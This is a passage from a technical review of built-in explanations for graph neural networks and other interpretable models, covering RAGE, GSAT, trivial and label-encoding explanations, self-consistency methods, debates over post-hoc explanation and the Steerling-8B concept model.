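The bilevel scheme is also slow to train. On Lactam, each pass through the data takes 3.25 seconds, compared with 0.20 for GIN and 0.33 for GSAT. In 2023, training on Mutagenicity took 54 minutes, compared with about seven for GIN and 76 for PGExplainer. But once trained, RAGE handles the Lactam test molecules in 0.025 seconds, while GNNExplainer takes 112.

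### Does the classifier use only the explanation?

Luong and colleagues write that feeding the explanation to the GNN "guarantees that no information outside of the explanation is used for prediction". Whether that is true depends on what counts as the explanation.

The guarantee is false if the explanation is the few bonds with the highest weights, which are what a chemist would look at and what the precision scores measure. It holds trivially if the explanation is everything the classifier receives, but that is the whole molecule, including every atom and bond, with some bonds weighted more heavily than others.

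One reason is that bonds with low weights still pass information. The function that produces the weights can get close to zero but never reaches it, and a GNN multiplies each weight by the value the neighbouring atom sends. Suppose an atom has two neighbours that send the values 1 and 20, over bonds with weights of 0.98 and 0.05. The contributions are 0.98 and 1.00, so the nearly invisible bond contributes slightly more than the highlighted one.

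RAGE's weights are not always well separated. On BenLac, most bonds in the correct explanation have weights near 1. But when Luong and colleagues drew the examples from BenLacM, they stretched each molecule's weights to make the differences easier to see, so the drawings show a sharper contrast than the weights the classifier used.

Information can also reach the classifier through the atoms' features, because RAGE changes only the table of bonds. If the explainer set every bond's weight to exactly zero, no atom would receive anything from its neighbours, but each would still have its own vector. The classifier averages the vectors of all the atoms, so it could work out what share of the molecule is nitrogen, oxygen or chlorine. A molecule without nitrogen can't contain a nitro or an amino group, so the classifier could rule out both even though the explanation showed no bonds.

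*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same two gaps in RAGE and GSAT. It reports that setting RAGE's low weights to exactly zero raised its faithfulness score on BBBP from 33 to 46 out of 100. Both gaps therefore come from design choices that a later version could change.

The remaining route, label encoding, is harder to block because it goes through the explainer. The explainer weights each bond using atom vectors that already contain information from several bonds away, so an amino group's weight can depend on whether a chlorine atom is next to it. The classifier can then respond to the chlorine without receiving anything from it directly. Setting low weights to zero would not help, because the presence or absence of the amino group would then carry the same information.

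RAGE's design may encourage this. The explainer and the classifier can share one GNN, and Luong and colleagues found that sharing gave slightly better accuracy. They reason that a good subgraph learner is naturally a good classifier. But an explainer that is a good classifier could also easily make the prediction itself and pass it on through the weights.

### Could a person work out the bond weights?

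To reproduce RAGE's prediction for a new molecule, a person would first have to work out how much weight the explainer would give each of the molecule's bonds. That depends on the explainer's fixed parameters, and the person has neither those nor the classifier's.

The 2023 explainer was small for a neural network. It had three GNN layers with vectors of 20 numbers, followed by a single layer that scored each bond. For Mutagenicity, where each atom starts with 14 features, it had about 1,100 weights (14 × 20 + 20 × 20 + 20 × 20 for the GNN, and 40 for the final layer). Applying them to an average molecule of 30 atoms takes more than 30,000 multiplications. The revision uses five layers with vectors of 300 numbers, and a single 300 × 300 matrix has 90,000 weights.

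Nobody would do this by hand, but a person might learn roughly how the explainer behaves by studying its output. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, tested this for two models that classify film reviews from the words a selector picks out. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and kept the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The selection still changed in 34% of these cases for one model and 23% for the other, sometimes several words away from the replacement.

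They then showed graduate students who knew machine learning ten examples of a selector's choices. Next, the students saw sentences before and after a replacement and had to match each version with the words the selector had picked from it. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, where guessing would give about 40. The study was small and tested fine differences, so a person could fail at it and still know roughly what kinds of words a selector prefers. But Zheng and colleagues fairly object to the design as a whole that if nobody understands why the selector chose those words, accepting the choice is much like accepting the prediction of an ordinary black box.

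If a chemist runs RAGE to compute the weights for a new molecule, RAGE also gives the prediction, so the chemist has nothing left to reproduce. The explanations are more useful if the chemist can learn a rule from them and apply it without running the model. On Lactam, a few molecules with the ring highlighted would probably be enough to learn the rule. PGExplainer's highlights should work just as well, since its precision on Lactam is slightly higher than RAGE's.

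BenLac is a harder case, and the one where RAGE has its largest lead in precision over PGExplainer. A positive molecule in this dataset has a lactam and no benzoyl group. Even a perfect explanation of such a molecule can highlight only the lactam, because a missing group has no bonds to highlight. Of the 300 molecules with a lactam, 200 also have a benzoyl group and are negative. A reader who studied only the positive examples and concluded that a lactam means "positive" would be wrong about two thirds of the molecules that contain one.

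## Whether built-in explanations are faithful and stable

Most of the evidence on RAGE comes from its designers. Other researchers have tested similar ante-hoc models and found that some explanations match what the model uses to make its predictions, while others are almost unrelated to it.

### Explanations against random subgraphs

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) ran the first tests of this kind, on three designs. GISST scores edges and penalizes high scores. ProtGNN and PIGNN compare a graph with prototypes learned in training, then show the part of the graph that matched best. PIGNN has two versions, P and T.

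The team tested sufficiency by running each trained model on the explanation alone, and necessity by running it on the rest of the graph. Few predictions should change in the first test and many in the second. They repeated both tests with random subgraphs of the same size. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and model | Only explanation left | Only random part left | Explanation removed | Random part removed |
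|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP, GISST | 29 | 21 | 16 | 20 |
| BBBP, PIGNN-P | 7 | 20 | 33 | 22 |
| MUTAG, ProtGNN | 10 | 18 | 34 | 20 |
| BA-2Motifs, GISST | 14 | 32 | 51 | 52 |
| BA-2Motifs, PIGNN-P | 59 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| BA-2Motifs, PIGNN-T | 21 | 57 | 58 | 56 |

Each artificial graph in BA-2Motifs contains either a ring of five nodes or a house-shaped motif, which determines its label. PIGNN-P classified all the graphs correctly. But removing the part of the graph it gave as its explanation changed only 1% of the predictions, while removing a random part changed 50%, so the model hardly needed the parts its explanations picked out. On BBBP, PIGNN-P's explanations were clearly better than random ones.

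ProtGNN's score of 10% on MUTAG is less impressive given that random subgraphs of the molecules score 18%. On a smoother measure, which tracks the predicted probabilities, ProtGNN's explanations and the random subgraphs both got a perfect score.

These results count more against prototype models than against RAGE or GSAT. ProtGNN and PIGNN classify the whole graph and choose what to highlight afterwards. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such explanations are faithful to the prototypes but lose accuracy when translated into nodes and edges. GISST is closer to RAGE. When only the explanation was left in the graph, GISST did better than random on three datasets but worse on BBBP, where its results varied widely between runs.

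### The smallest part that keeps the label

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that training self-explainable graph neural networks rewards what they call trivial explanations. A trivial explanation is a smallest part of the graph that by itself gets the same prediction as the whole graph.

To see why training favours them, take a model that is always right and gives every edge a score of exactly 0 or 1. GISST's loss is the classification error plus a penalty on the scores. The error is already as low as it can be, so only the penalty can still fall:

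$$\lambda\,\frac{|R|}{|E|}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of edges in the explanation, $|E|$ is the number in the graph, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The loss is lowest when $R$ is the smallest subgraph that keeps the right label. The same holds for GSAT, except that its unimportant edges converge to a fixed value such as 0.7 instead of 0.

Such an explanation can leave out what the model checks. For example, suppose two models classify small graphs. The any-edge model outputs "yes" if the graph has at least one edge, and the every-node model outputs "yes" if every node has an edge.

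| Graph | Any-edge model | Its trivial explanation | Every-node model | Its trivial explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3 | yes | any one edge | yes | any one edge |
| Edge 1–2, with node 3 unattached | yes | edge 1–2 | no | any one node |

On the triangle, the every-node model can give edge 1–2 as its explanation. That edge gets the right label by itself, because both of its nodes have an edge, but the explanation omits node 3, which the model also had to check. Someone who learned from this that edge 1–2 means "yes" would be wrong about the second graph. The explanation for that graph's "no" may not help either. The answer is "no" because of node 3, but node 1 is an equally valid trivial explanation, since any node by itself has no edge.

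Azzolin and colleagues prove that these two models have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree. A reader can therefore tell the any-edge model from the every-node model only by finding a graph on which their predictions differ, and this requires only the predictions. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, unlike in the earlier example of model A, where two sets of scores revealed all the weights.

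A second theorem says that trivial explanations can have zero faithfulness. The measure combines two scores:

$$\mathrm{Suf} = e^{-s}, \qquad \mathrm{Nec} = 1 - e^{-n}$$

Here $s$ is the share of changes outside the explanation that alter the prediction, and $n$ is the share of changes inside it that do. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is zero if either is. Suppose the any-edge model explains the triangle with edge 1–2. Deleting that edge leaves two others, so the answer stays "yes". Both $n$ and faithfulness are therefore 0. Only an explanation that lists all three edges would score higher.

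This theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Edge 1–2 is enough for the any-edge model's answer, and the measure penalizes it because other edges would have been enough too. The theorem about identical explanations is a more serious problem for predicting a model, because it applies even when the reader sees every explanation.

### Where trivial explanations work

Trivial explanations are much better when the label depends on whether the graph contains a particular structure, called a motif. If a model predicts "mutagenic" whenever a molecule contains a nitro group, the smallest part of the molecule that keeps this prediction is a nitro group. Adding back any of the other atoms and bonds can't change the prediction. An explanation that has this property and from which nothing can be left out is called a prime implicant. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for positive predictions in motif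 tasks, every trivial explanation is a prime implicant.

The theorem doesn't extend to negative predictions. For a molecule that the nitro-group model classifies as harmless, any single atom is a trivial explanation. Even a prime implicant covers only combinations of parts in the molecule being explained. In BenLac, for example, the lactam alone is a prime implicant, although the label also depends on the absence of a benzoyl group.

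One could train models to produce prime implicants for every task, but prime implicants can be very large. For example, one for the every-node model needs enough edges to reach every node. Checking a prime implicant may also require running the model on an enormous number of subgraphs.

Azzolin and colleagues expect their results to apply to many post-hoc explainers as well, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, because these also look for the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction.

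### A separate channel for rules

Some patterns are easy to state as a rule but hard to show as a subgraph. For example, if a graph is positive when it has more blue nodes than red ones, no small set of edges can show this. Azzolin and colleagues therefore designed a model with two channels. One is an ordinary self-explainable GNN, and the other adds up the features of all the nodes and applies a linear formula with few weights. A small network combines the two outputs, and all three parts are trained together.

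They tested it on artificial graphs where they knew the rule. On the task with red and blue nodes, the model used only the linear channel and classified every test graph correctly. Switching off the GNN channel made no difference, while switching off the linear channel reduced accuracy to 50%. In another task, a graph was positive if it had a cycle and at least two red nodes. The model used the GNN to find the cycle and the formula to count red nodes, and switching off either channel reduced accuracy to chance or close to it.

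The dual-channel model was more accurate than SMGNN, the team's own extension of GISST, on some sets of unfamiliar graphs and less accurate on others. On two sets for the cycle task, it reached 93% and 98% accuracy, compared with 55% and 75% for SMGNN. On one set for a motif task, it reached 43%, compared with 62% for SMGNN. On real data, adding the second channel changed performance by two points at most.

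The linear channel comes closer than a highlighted subgraph to meeting the standard set out in the 2023 argument, because a person who reads the rule "more blue than red" can apply it to a new graph without running the model. For mutagenic molecules, however, the dual-channel model relied on the GNN alone, so a chemist would still get a subgraph and no rule.

### Explanations that carry only a code

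Trivial explanations at least contain something that suffices for the prediction, but Azzolin and colleagues proved that GSAT can also produce explanations that don't, because they encode the label in irrelevant nodes. In their example, every graph has some red and blue nodes, plus exactly one green and one violet node. The label is "yes" if there are more blue nodes than red. The explainer counts the red and blue nodes, then highlights the violet node for "yes" and the green node for "no". The classifier sees only the highlighted node and predicts the label from its colour.

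An ordinary sufficiency test can miss this. For example, suppose a graph has five red nodes, three blue ones and a green one, and the model answers "no" with the green node as the explanation. If someone deletes everything except the green node and runs the model again, the graph has no red or blue nodes. Blue nodes still don't outnumber red ones, so the explainer highlights the green node again and the answer is still "no".

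Azzolin and colleagues propose a stricter test, EST, which adds various parts of the original graph back to the explanation. If one of the test graphs contains the green node, the violet node and the three blue nodes, blue is ahead, so the answer becomes "yes" and EST rejects the explanation.

A developer could deliberately train a model to produce such explanations, but they also appeared in ordinary training. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each test rejected.

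| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by deleting the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
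| Film reviews | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

On the digits, SMGNN highlighted background pixels, while GSAT correctly highlighted the digit. On film reviews, SMGNN highlighted emotional words. GSAT's perfect score there means little, because its explanation was the entire review. On MUTAG, both models highlighted single atoms that provide little information about the label, instead of groups such as NO2.

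The rejection rates probably overstate the problem. The team had tuned the models to produce small explanations, and EST rejects an explanation if even one of up to 50 test graphs changes the prediction. Some of those graphs look unlike anything in the training data, which could change the prediction by itself. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms to miss fewer bad explanations. Still, the background pixels and single atoms are visible failures that don't depend on the test.

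### Retraining and spare bonds

Small explanations may act as a code for the prediction, while large ones can include bonds that don't matter. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, argue that these irrelevant bonds are also why models trained with different seeds give different explanations. If the penalty on size is weak, giving a useless bond a high score adds little to the loss, so another training run may pick other useless bonds.

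Developers can easily end up with a weak penalty because they usually choose its strength by accuracy on held-out molecules, which extra bonds don't necessarily reduce. One setting also may not suit all molecules, since they differ in how much of their structure matters.

Tai and colleagues found redundancy hard to eliminate, and recommend combining the explanations of several separately trained models. Using five models takes about five times as much computation as using one. As with averaged SHAP scores, the combined explanation may not match what any one model used.

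### Running the model on its own explanation

The same team then found that a single model can give inconsistent explanations. If a chemist runs the model again on the weighted molecule that the explainer produced, some bonds get different scores. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened mainly to bonds outside the correct explanation.

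*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces self-inconsistency to the atom vectors used to score each bond, which depend on the neighbouring atoms. Suppose an atom receives a value of 1 from each of four neighbours, for a total of 4. If the explainer then gives the four bonds weights of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the total falls to 1.5 on the second run. This changes the atom's vector and may change the scores of its bonds.

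Tai and colleagues hypothesize that an important bond keeps its score because it comes from stable features, such as which elements the bond joins, while the scores of many other bonds depend on their surroundings. Tests on BA-2Motifs fit this hypothesis. With a weak size penalty, the scores of unimportant edges tended to change with their neighbours' scores, while important edges stayed mostly steady. With a very strong penalty, the important edges became unsteady too, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer these stable signals from behaviour and can't observe them directly.

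The team has proposed two remedies. Self-consistency training adds a penalty for the difference between the first and second explanations and adjusts the explainer and classifier to reduce it. Self-denoising needs no training. It lowers the score $m$ of each bond according to how much the score changed, $\Delta$:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,\Delta)\,m\big)$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a ring bond scores 0.70 on the first run and 0.30 on the second, while a nitro bond scores 0.65 and then 0.63. With $\eta = 1$, the ring bond drops to 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 and the nitro bond to 0.65 × 0.98 = 0.64, so the nitro bond now ranks higher.

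The table gives the explanation AUC of three models on two sets of molecules. GAT is an attention network with no size penalty.

| Dataset and model | Original | Self-denoising | Self-consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene, GSAT | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| Benzene, SMGNN | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Benzene, GAT | 83.5 | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| Mutagenicity, GSAT | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Mutagenicity, SMGNN | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
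| Mutagenicity, GAT | 91.7 | 93.1 | 81.8 |

With GIN, a standard GNN design, self-denoising improved the AUC in all 16 combinations of model and dataset and added about 4–6% to the running time. It usually helped with two other GNN designs too, though a few scores fell slightly.

GAT's drop to 81.8 shows how self-consistency training can go wrong. The average bond score rose to 99.99 out of 100, so the explanation was practically the whole molecule. Such an explanation is perfectly consistent because running the model on it changes nothing. It also passed the sufficiency test on every molecule. Adding a size penalty raised the AUC to 98.3.

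Consistency therefore can't establish faithfulness. The project page for *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* presents consistency as a consequence of faithfulness, but a model can be consistent without being faithful. In the example with coloured nodes, the model based its answer on the red and blue nodes, yet running it on the green node returns the green node.

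The AUC figures can't establish it either, because they measure plausibility. GSAT's 99.0 on Mutagenicity doesn't mean its classifier ignores bonds outside the expected explanation, so the score is compatible with EST's finding that many of GSAT's explanations on MUTAG are incomplete. Azzolin and colleagues had already warned that even measures of faithfulness aren't interchangeable, because an explanation can score well on one and badly on another.

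Self-denoising also makes the distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanation less clear, because it edits the scores after training. Unless the developer also gives the corrected scores to the classifier, a chemist may see scores that the classifier never received. Tai and colleagues found that giving the classifier the corrected scores usually changes accuracy only slightly, and that briefly retraining it on them helps.

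*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) also runs the model on its own explanations, but for a different purpose. It reports that repeating this step improves classification, especially when the training data contain strong misleading clues.

### Concepts and prototypes

Some image models have other kinds of built-in explanations. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "webbed feet" for a photograph of a bird, then computes the class from those concepts alone, often with a simple linear formula. A person can follow the formula by hand, which is an advantage over a GNN classifier that takes weighted bonds as input.

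However, an ordinary neural network still maps the pixels to concepts. Training rewards correct predictions of "webbed feet", even if they aren't based on the feet. If most of the web-footed birds in the training photographs are on water, the network can predict the concept from the water instead of the feet. Someone who sees a duck on grass would expect the model to report webbed feet, and could be wrong.

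A network trained only on the final label can learn the concepts reversed. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A network that reports each concept as present when it is absent, and absent when it is present, still gets every label right. Labelling the concepts in the training data prevents this particular mistake, but someone has to provide those labels. Azzolin and colleagues note that researchers have found failures like those with the green and violet nodes in concept bottleneck models.

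Prototype models have a comparable weakness, because people may not be able to interpret the learned prototypes. Prototypes can also become too similar to each other, so an explanation that lists five may repeat the same evidence five times. PIGNN-T has a training term that keeps its concepts distinct. Its explanations were far more faithful than PIGNN-P's on BA-2Motifs but less faithful on BBBP. Keeping concepts distinct therefore does not reliably make explanations more faithful, and other differences between the two versions may also have affected the results.

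### Dependence on the weights after joint training

Joint training does not remove the dependence on weights to which the 2023 argument objected. It moves part of it into the explainer.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that, in the coloured-node example, a model that highlights violet for "yes" and green for "no" and a model that uses the colours the other way round can both be optimal. The two models give the same answer for every graph but opposite explanations, and they differ only in their weights. Ordinary retraining has milder effects, but in an example from Tai and colleagues, five separately trained SMGNN models still highlighted noticeably different parts of the same graph. Self-consistency training made their explanations more alike.

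Joint training removes one source of variation. After training, models such as GSAT compute their scores without random sampling, so the same molecule always gets the same explanation, unlike with GNNExplainer. PGExplainer, a post-hoc method, has the same advantage without joint training because it also reuses a trained scoring network.

The remaining dependence matters most to a person trying to predict the model when the developer retrains the model. Someone who had learned that violet means "yes" would misread every explanation from a new version that swapped the colours, even though its predictions were the same.

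## The general case for building interpretability in, and the replies

Years before RAGE, Rudin made a case for interpretable models that applies to any kind of network. Rudin argues that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation to make predictions and wouldn't need the black box. So any explanation of a black box that people still need is wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where. Rudin adds that people often don't need the black box, because an interpretable model would be about as accurate.

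### If an explanation were perfect

Model A shows why this argument is strong. Anyone who has the rule "yes if $c$ is absent and at least one of $a$ and $b$ is present" no longer needs A's weights. The only reason the shorter rule "yes if $a$ is present" cannot replace A is that it is sometimes wrong.

However, the argument applies only to explanations that make predictions of their own. The statement "Without this nitro group the network would have predicted harmless" can be completely true, but nobody could use it to classify the next molecule. An explanation can also match the network on every input and be no easier to follow, as a printout of the weights would be. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a dilemma in which a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, and a simplified one must be partly false.

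Rudin's argument also raises a difficulty for the 2023 requirement that explanations let people approximately reproduce a model's decisions. If chemists could approximate RAGE's decisions without running it, they would need RAGE only for the molecules where their approximation fails.

The claim that accurate interpretable models often exist is strongest for tabular data, where a short scorecard can compete with a neural network on accuracy, and much weaker for language. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but argues that the choice Rudin offered is no longer available in many domains, because institutions now build on large language models and "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree".

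Leonelli's alternative is to have something other than the language model make the decision. In a system for welfare benefits, for example, the language model would read an application and fill in variables such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with stated probabilities for how they depend on one another, would then compute whether the applicant is eligible. If the values were inconsistent, the network would have the language model check them again. An applicant could see which variable counted against them and dispute it.

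This is a conceptual proposal, and Leonelli treats converting language into variables as an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads someone's income as another believable figure, the Bayesian network's calculations will be transparent but based on the wrong number.

### What users need

Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, start from the people who act on predictions, such as patients and students. They list five needs. An explanation should:

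- arrive within seconds
- reflect how the network reached its decision, or at least come with a level of confidence
- suggest something a person can do
- make sense to people outside computer science
- stay consistent across similar cases

They argue that current post-hoc methods fall short on all of these. An explanation often takes tens of minutes to compute, usually comes with no indication of how far to trust it, and may change with a different random seed. Experts can't easily settle which explanation is right, because they tend to prefer those that match what they already believe.

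Some of these complaints apply to particular methods more than to post-hoc explanation in general. PGExplainer explains a new molecule in a single pass, and RCExplainer is fairly repeatable. In both post-hoc and ante-hoc methods, whether an explanation is understandable or useful also depends on the input features. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this for their own design, InterpretCC. When it classifies breast tumours from measurements of cell nuclei, the explanation lists measurements that a patient cannot change.

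One part of InterpretCC selects which groups of features the rest of the model may use for each input. People can define the groups in advance, and each group has its own small network. Easy cases need few groups, so their explanations are short, while harder cases can use more. Swamy and colleagues say the design aims to guarantee with "100% certainty" that the explanation is accurate, because the model uses only the selected groups.

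But the part of the model that chooses the groups also takes the other features as input, so its choice can carry information that the explanation doesn't show. This is what happens with the heart patients whose troponin level decides which scan the model uses. Knowing which groups the model used also isn't enough to work out how the small networks combined them.

The team's other proposal, I2MD, compares saved versions of a model from different stages of training. Developers can extract the facts a language model has learned at each stage, see which skills are missing and add suitable training data. This could help developers a lot, but it doesn't explain individual predictions and is too slow to run with each one. Extracting facts from a saved model is also closer to post-hoc explanation than the paper's title suggests.

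### When the explainer has something to hide

A fast, readable explanation is of little use if the organisation giving it would rather hide the reason for its decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that must explain why it refused a loan. The applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, while the bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest.

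The bank can shape its explanations without cheating, through ordinary technical choices about the explanation method, the method's settings, the background data and the model itself. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, and a bank could offer whichever suited it. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for one type of model also worked for another type that had reached the same decision.

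On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. A person could not have known from these explanations whether the classifier had learned anything about cancer.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner makes the bank's explanations redundant. To check that the explanations match the model, the examiner has to be able to query the model. With that access, the examiner could test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates for men and women.

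This is a convincing argument against letting the bank choose the explanation, but a weaker one against post-hoc methods that the examiner chooses and runs. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and say that what matters is who designs them.

Ante-hoc models don't necessarily stop a dishonest developer from giving misleading explanations. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this against a dishonest developer. Azzolin and colleagues have since shown that a developer can train a self-explainable GNN to give misleading explanations. A short decision tree is safer because the bank can publish all of it, but the bank still chooses which of many equally accurate trees to use.

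Leonelli objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. That is fair for LIME's linear model, but anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual on it directly. Even so, as the credit example shows, the bank may choose the true counterfactual that suits it.

### Learning about the world instead of the model

Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can be useful when everyone involved wants the same thing, as in debugging or scientific research. Oh defends their use in science, where a researcher may care more about what an explanation suggests about the disease or molecule under study than about how well it matches the network, which is the critics' usual concern.

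Oh claims that post-hoc methods can provide "mediated understanding", in which experts turn a pattern suggested by the explanation into a hypothesis, test it by experiment, and use the result to decide what to look for next in the model. Oh also asks for "bounded factivity", meaning that researchers treat the explanation as true only within stated limits and keep track of what it simplifies.

Oh deliberately limits the defence to supervised models that researchers can inspect and that predict the phenomenon well. It also requires methods suited to the question, followed by proper testing. It excludes generative models and proprietary systems, so it does not cover a bank's secret credit model.

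The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of stained pancreas tissue. Their best network relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures, not on the insulin-producing beta cells that researchers usually emphasize. The explanations also led them to examine fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas. After accounting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

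The evidence for this finding is the measured distances, not the heat maps, so it would hold even if the maps had described the network badly. The study shows that explanations can suggest good hypotheses, but it doesn't show that anybody could predict the network's output. Some of the explanations were also not purely post-hoc, because they came from attention, which the network learned during training.

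Oh replies to Rudin that interpretable models are approximations too. Accepting a simple model as a rough picture of the world is, on this view, much like accepting a post-hoc explanation as a rough picture of a network. But a post-hoc explanation can go wrong twice. If $f$ is the true relationship, $h$ the network and $p$ the explanation, then

$$|p(x) - f(x)| \le |p(x) - h(x)| + |h(x) - f(x)|.$$

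Suppose a patient's true risk is 0.30, the network predicts 0.35 and the simplified explanation implies 0.45. The explanation is off by 0.15, of which 0.05 is the network's own error and 0.10 comes from simplifying the network. An interpretable model has only its own prediction error, so it could give a better picture of the disease even if it were slightly less accurate than the network.

Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and not having made "bounded factivity" measurable. This matters because testing each hypothesis costs money, and a drug developer would want to know how often an explainer's suggestions are right.

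### Training a model so that explanations can be tested

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) find fault with both post-hoc methods and models with built-in explanations. They argue that researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods and then debunking them, and that models with built-in explanations have disappointed because usually only part of the model is interpretable. A neural module network, for example, answers a question by writing a readable program such as "find, filter, take the largest number", but each step is a neural network that may not do what the step's name suggests.

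Of the three other directions they describe, one is to train a model so that an explanation method becomes faithful to it. This includes training an explainer and a predictor together, as L2X does, though they warn that the explainer may then encode the prediction. Another is to have a model write its own explanation, as chatbots do. They consider this dangerous for now, because such models learn from explanations that people find convincing, and those people don't know how the model works.

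The remaining direction is to train a model so that anyone can measure how faithful an explanation is. The usual test is to delete the words an explanation marks as important. This is unreliable because the damaged inputs are unlike anything in the training data, which is why Hooker and colleagues retrained their networks. If training includes many inputs with parts hidden at random, the damaged inputs resemble the training data, and the test can use the original model. A computer can then search for the explanation that scores best.

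This needs no special architecture, and researchers have done it with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. The search can be slow because the number of possible sets of words grows very quickly with the length of the text. The test measures only whether the explanation contains the right words. Madsen and colleagues set aside whether people can understand or use the explanation, which is the question the 2023 argument raised.

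### A language model with named concepts

Madsen has since moved to Guide Labs, whose language model, Steerling-8B, also hides words during training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues require that a user be able to find out, for any output, which input words mattered, which concepts contributed and which training texts the model represents as similar. They don't claim that those training texts caused the output.

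An attribution must also meet five conditions. The first three concern the model and the other two concern the reader:

- The quantities in the attribution take part in computing the output.
- The attribution predicts what happens when someone changes those quantities.
- Training has prepared the model for such changes.
- The names given to concepts describe them accurately.
- The concepts account for most of the prediction, and the attribution reports what is left over.

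To get the concepts, the team divided 6.6 million documents into about 44 million short passages and had another language model tag each one. They grouped the resulting 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tone of voice. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus with these concepts.

Nine annotators tried to name concepts from lists of words that were unusually common in passages containing them. In 55% of responses, they judged that the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17%, that the words were incoherent or noisy. In a follow-up on 34 concepts, people rated the library's names slightly above names that other people had written, but neither task involved predicting what Steerling would write.

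Steerling computes the score $s(y)$ of each possible next piece of text, $y$, as a sum:

$$s(y) = w_y \cdot k + w_y \cdot u + w_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

The vector $k$ is the sum of the named concepts, each multiplied by how active it is. The vector $u$ is the same sum for "unknown" concepts, which the model forms during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The term $w_y$ is a fixed set of weights for $y$.

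Suppose the concept "football" contributes 2.0 to the score for the word "goal", other named concepts contribute 0.5, unknown concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.4, for a total of 4.4. Removing "football" lowers the score to exactly 2.4, provided that the other contributions stay the same.

Training has to make the model use these parts as intended. The model learns to fill in hidden words and to detect the labelled concepts in each passage. One penalty trains the unknown concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, and another discourages overlap between the two groups. Training also switches off the remainder at random so that the model doesn't rely on it. Early in training, the correct concept labels often replace the model's own guesses, partly to stop a concept such as "sports" from also carrying information about gender.

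The attribution to input words is less exact. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the drop in the score when a mask replaces the word, but they estimate it with Integrated Gradients, which moves gradually from the mask's vector to the word's vector. The model was trained on masks and real words, not on blends of the two, although they say this path stays within what the model has seen in training.

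### What the concepts cost

To test whether the performance penalty from concepts grows with scale, the team trained much smaller models with and without them, varying the amount of computation by a factor of about 1,000. They conclude that the penalty is small and stays fixed as models grow. Part of the apparent improvement with scale comes from the smallest models, because the concept module makes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the small models look worse and the improvement look steeper.

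The table compares Steerling with other open models of similar size. Each column averages a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
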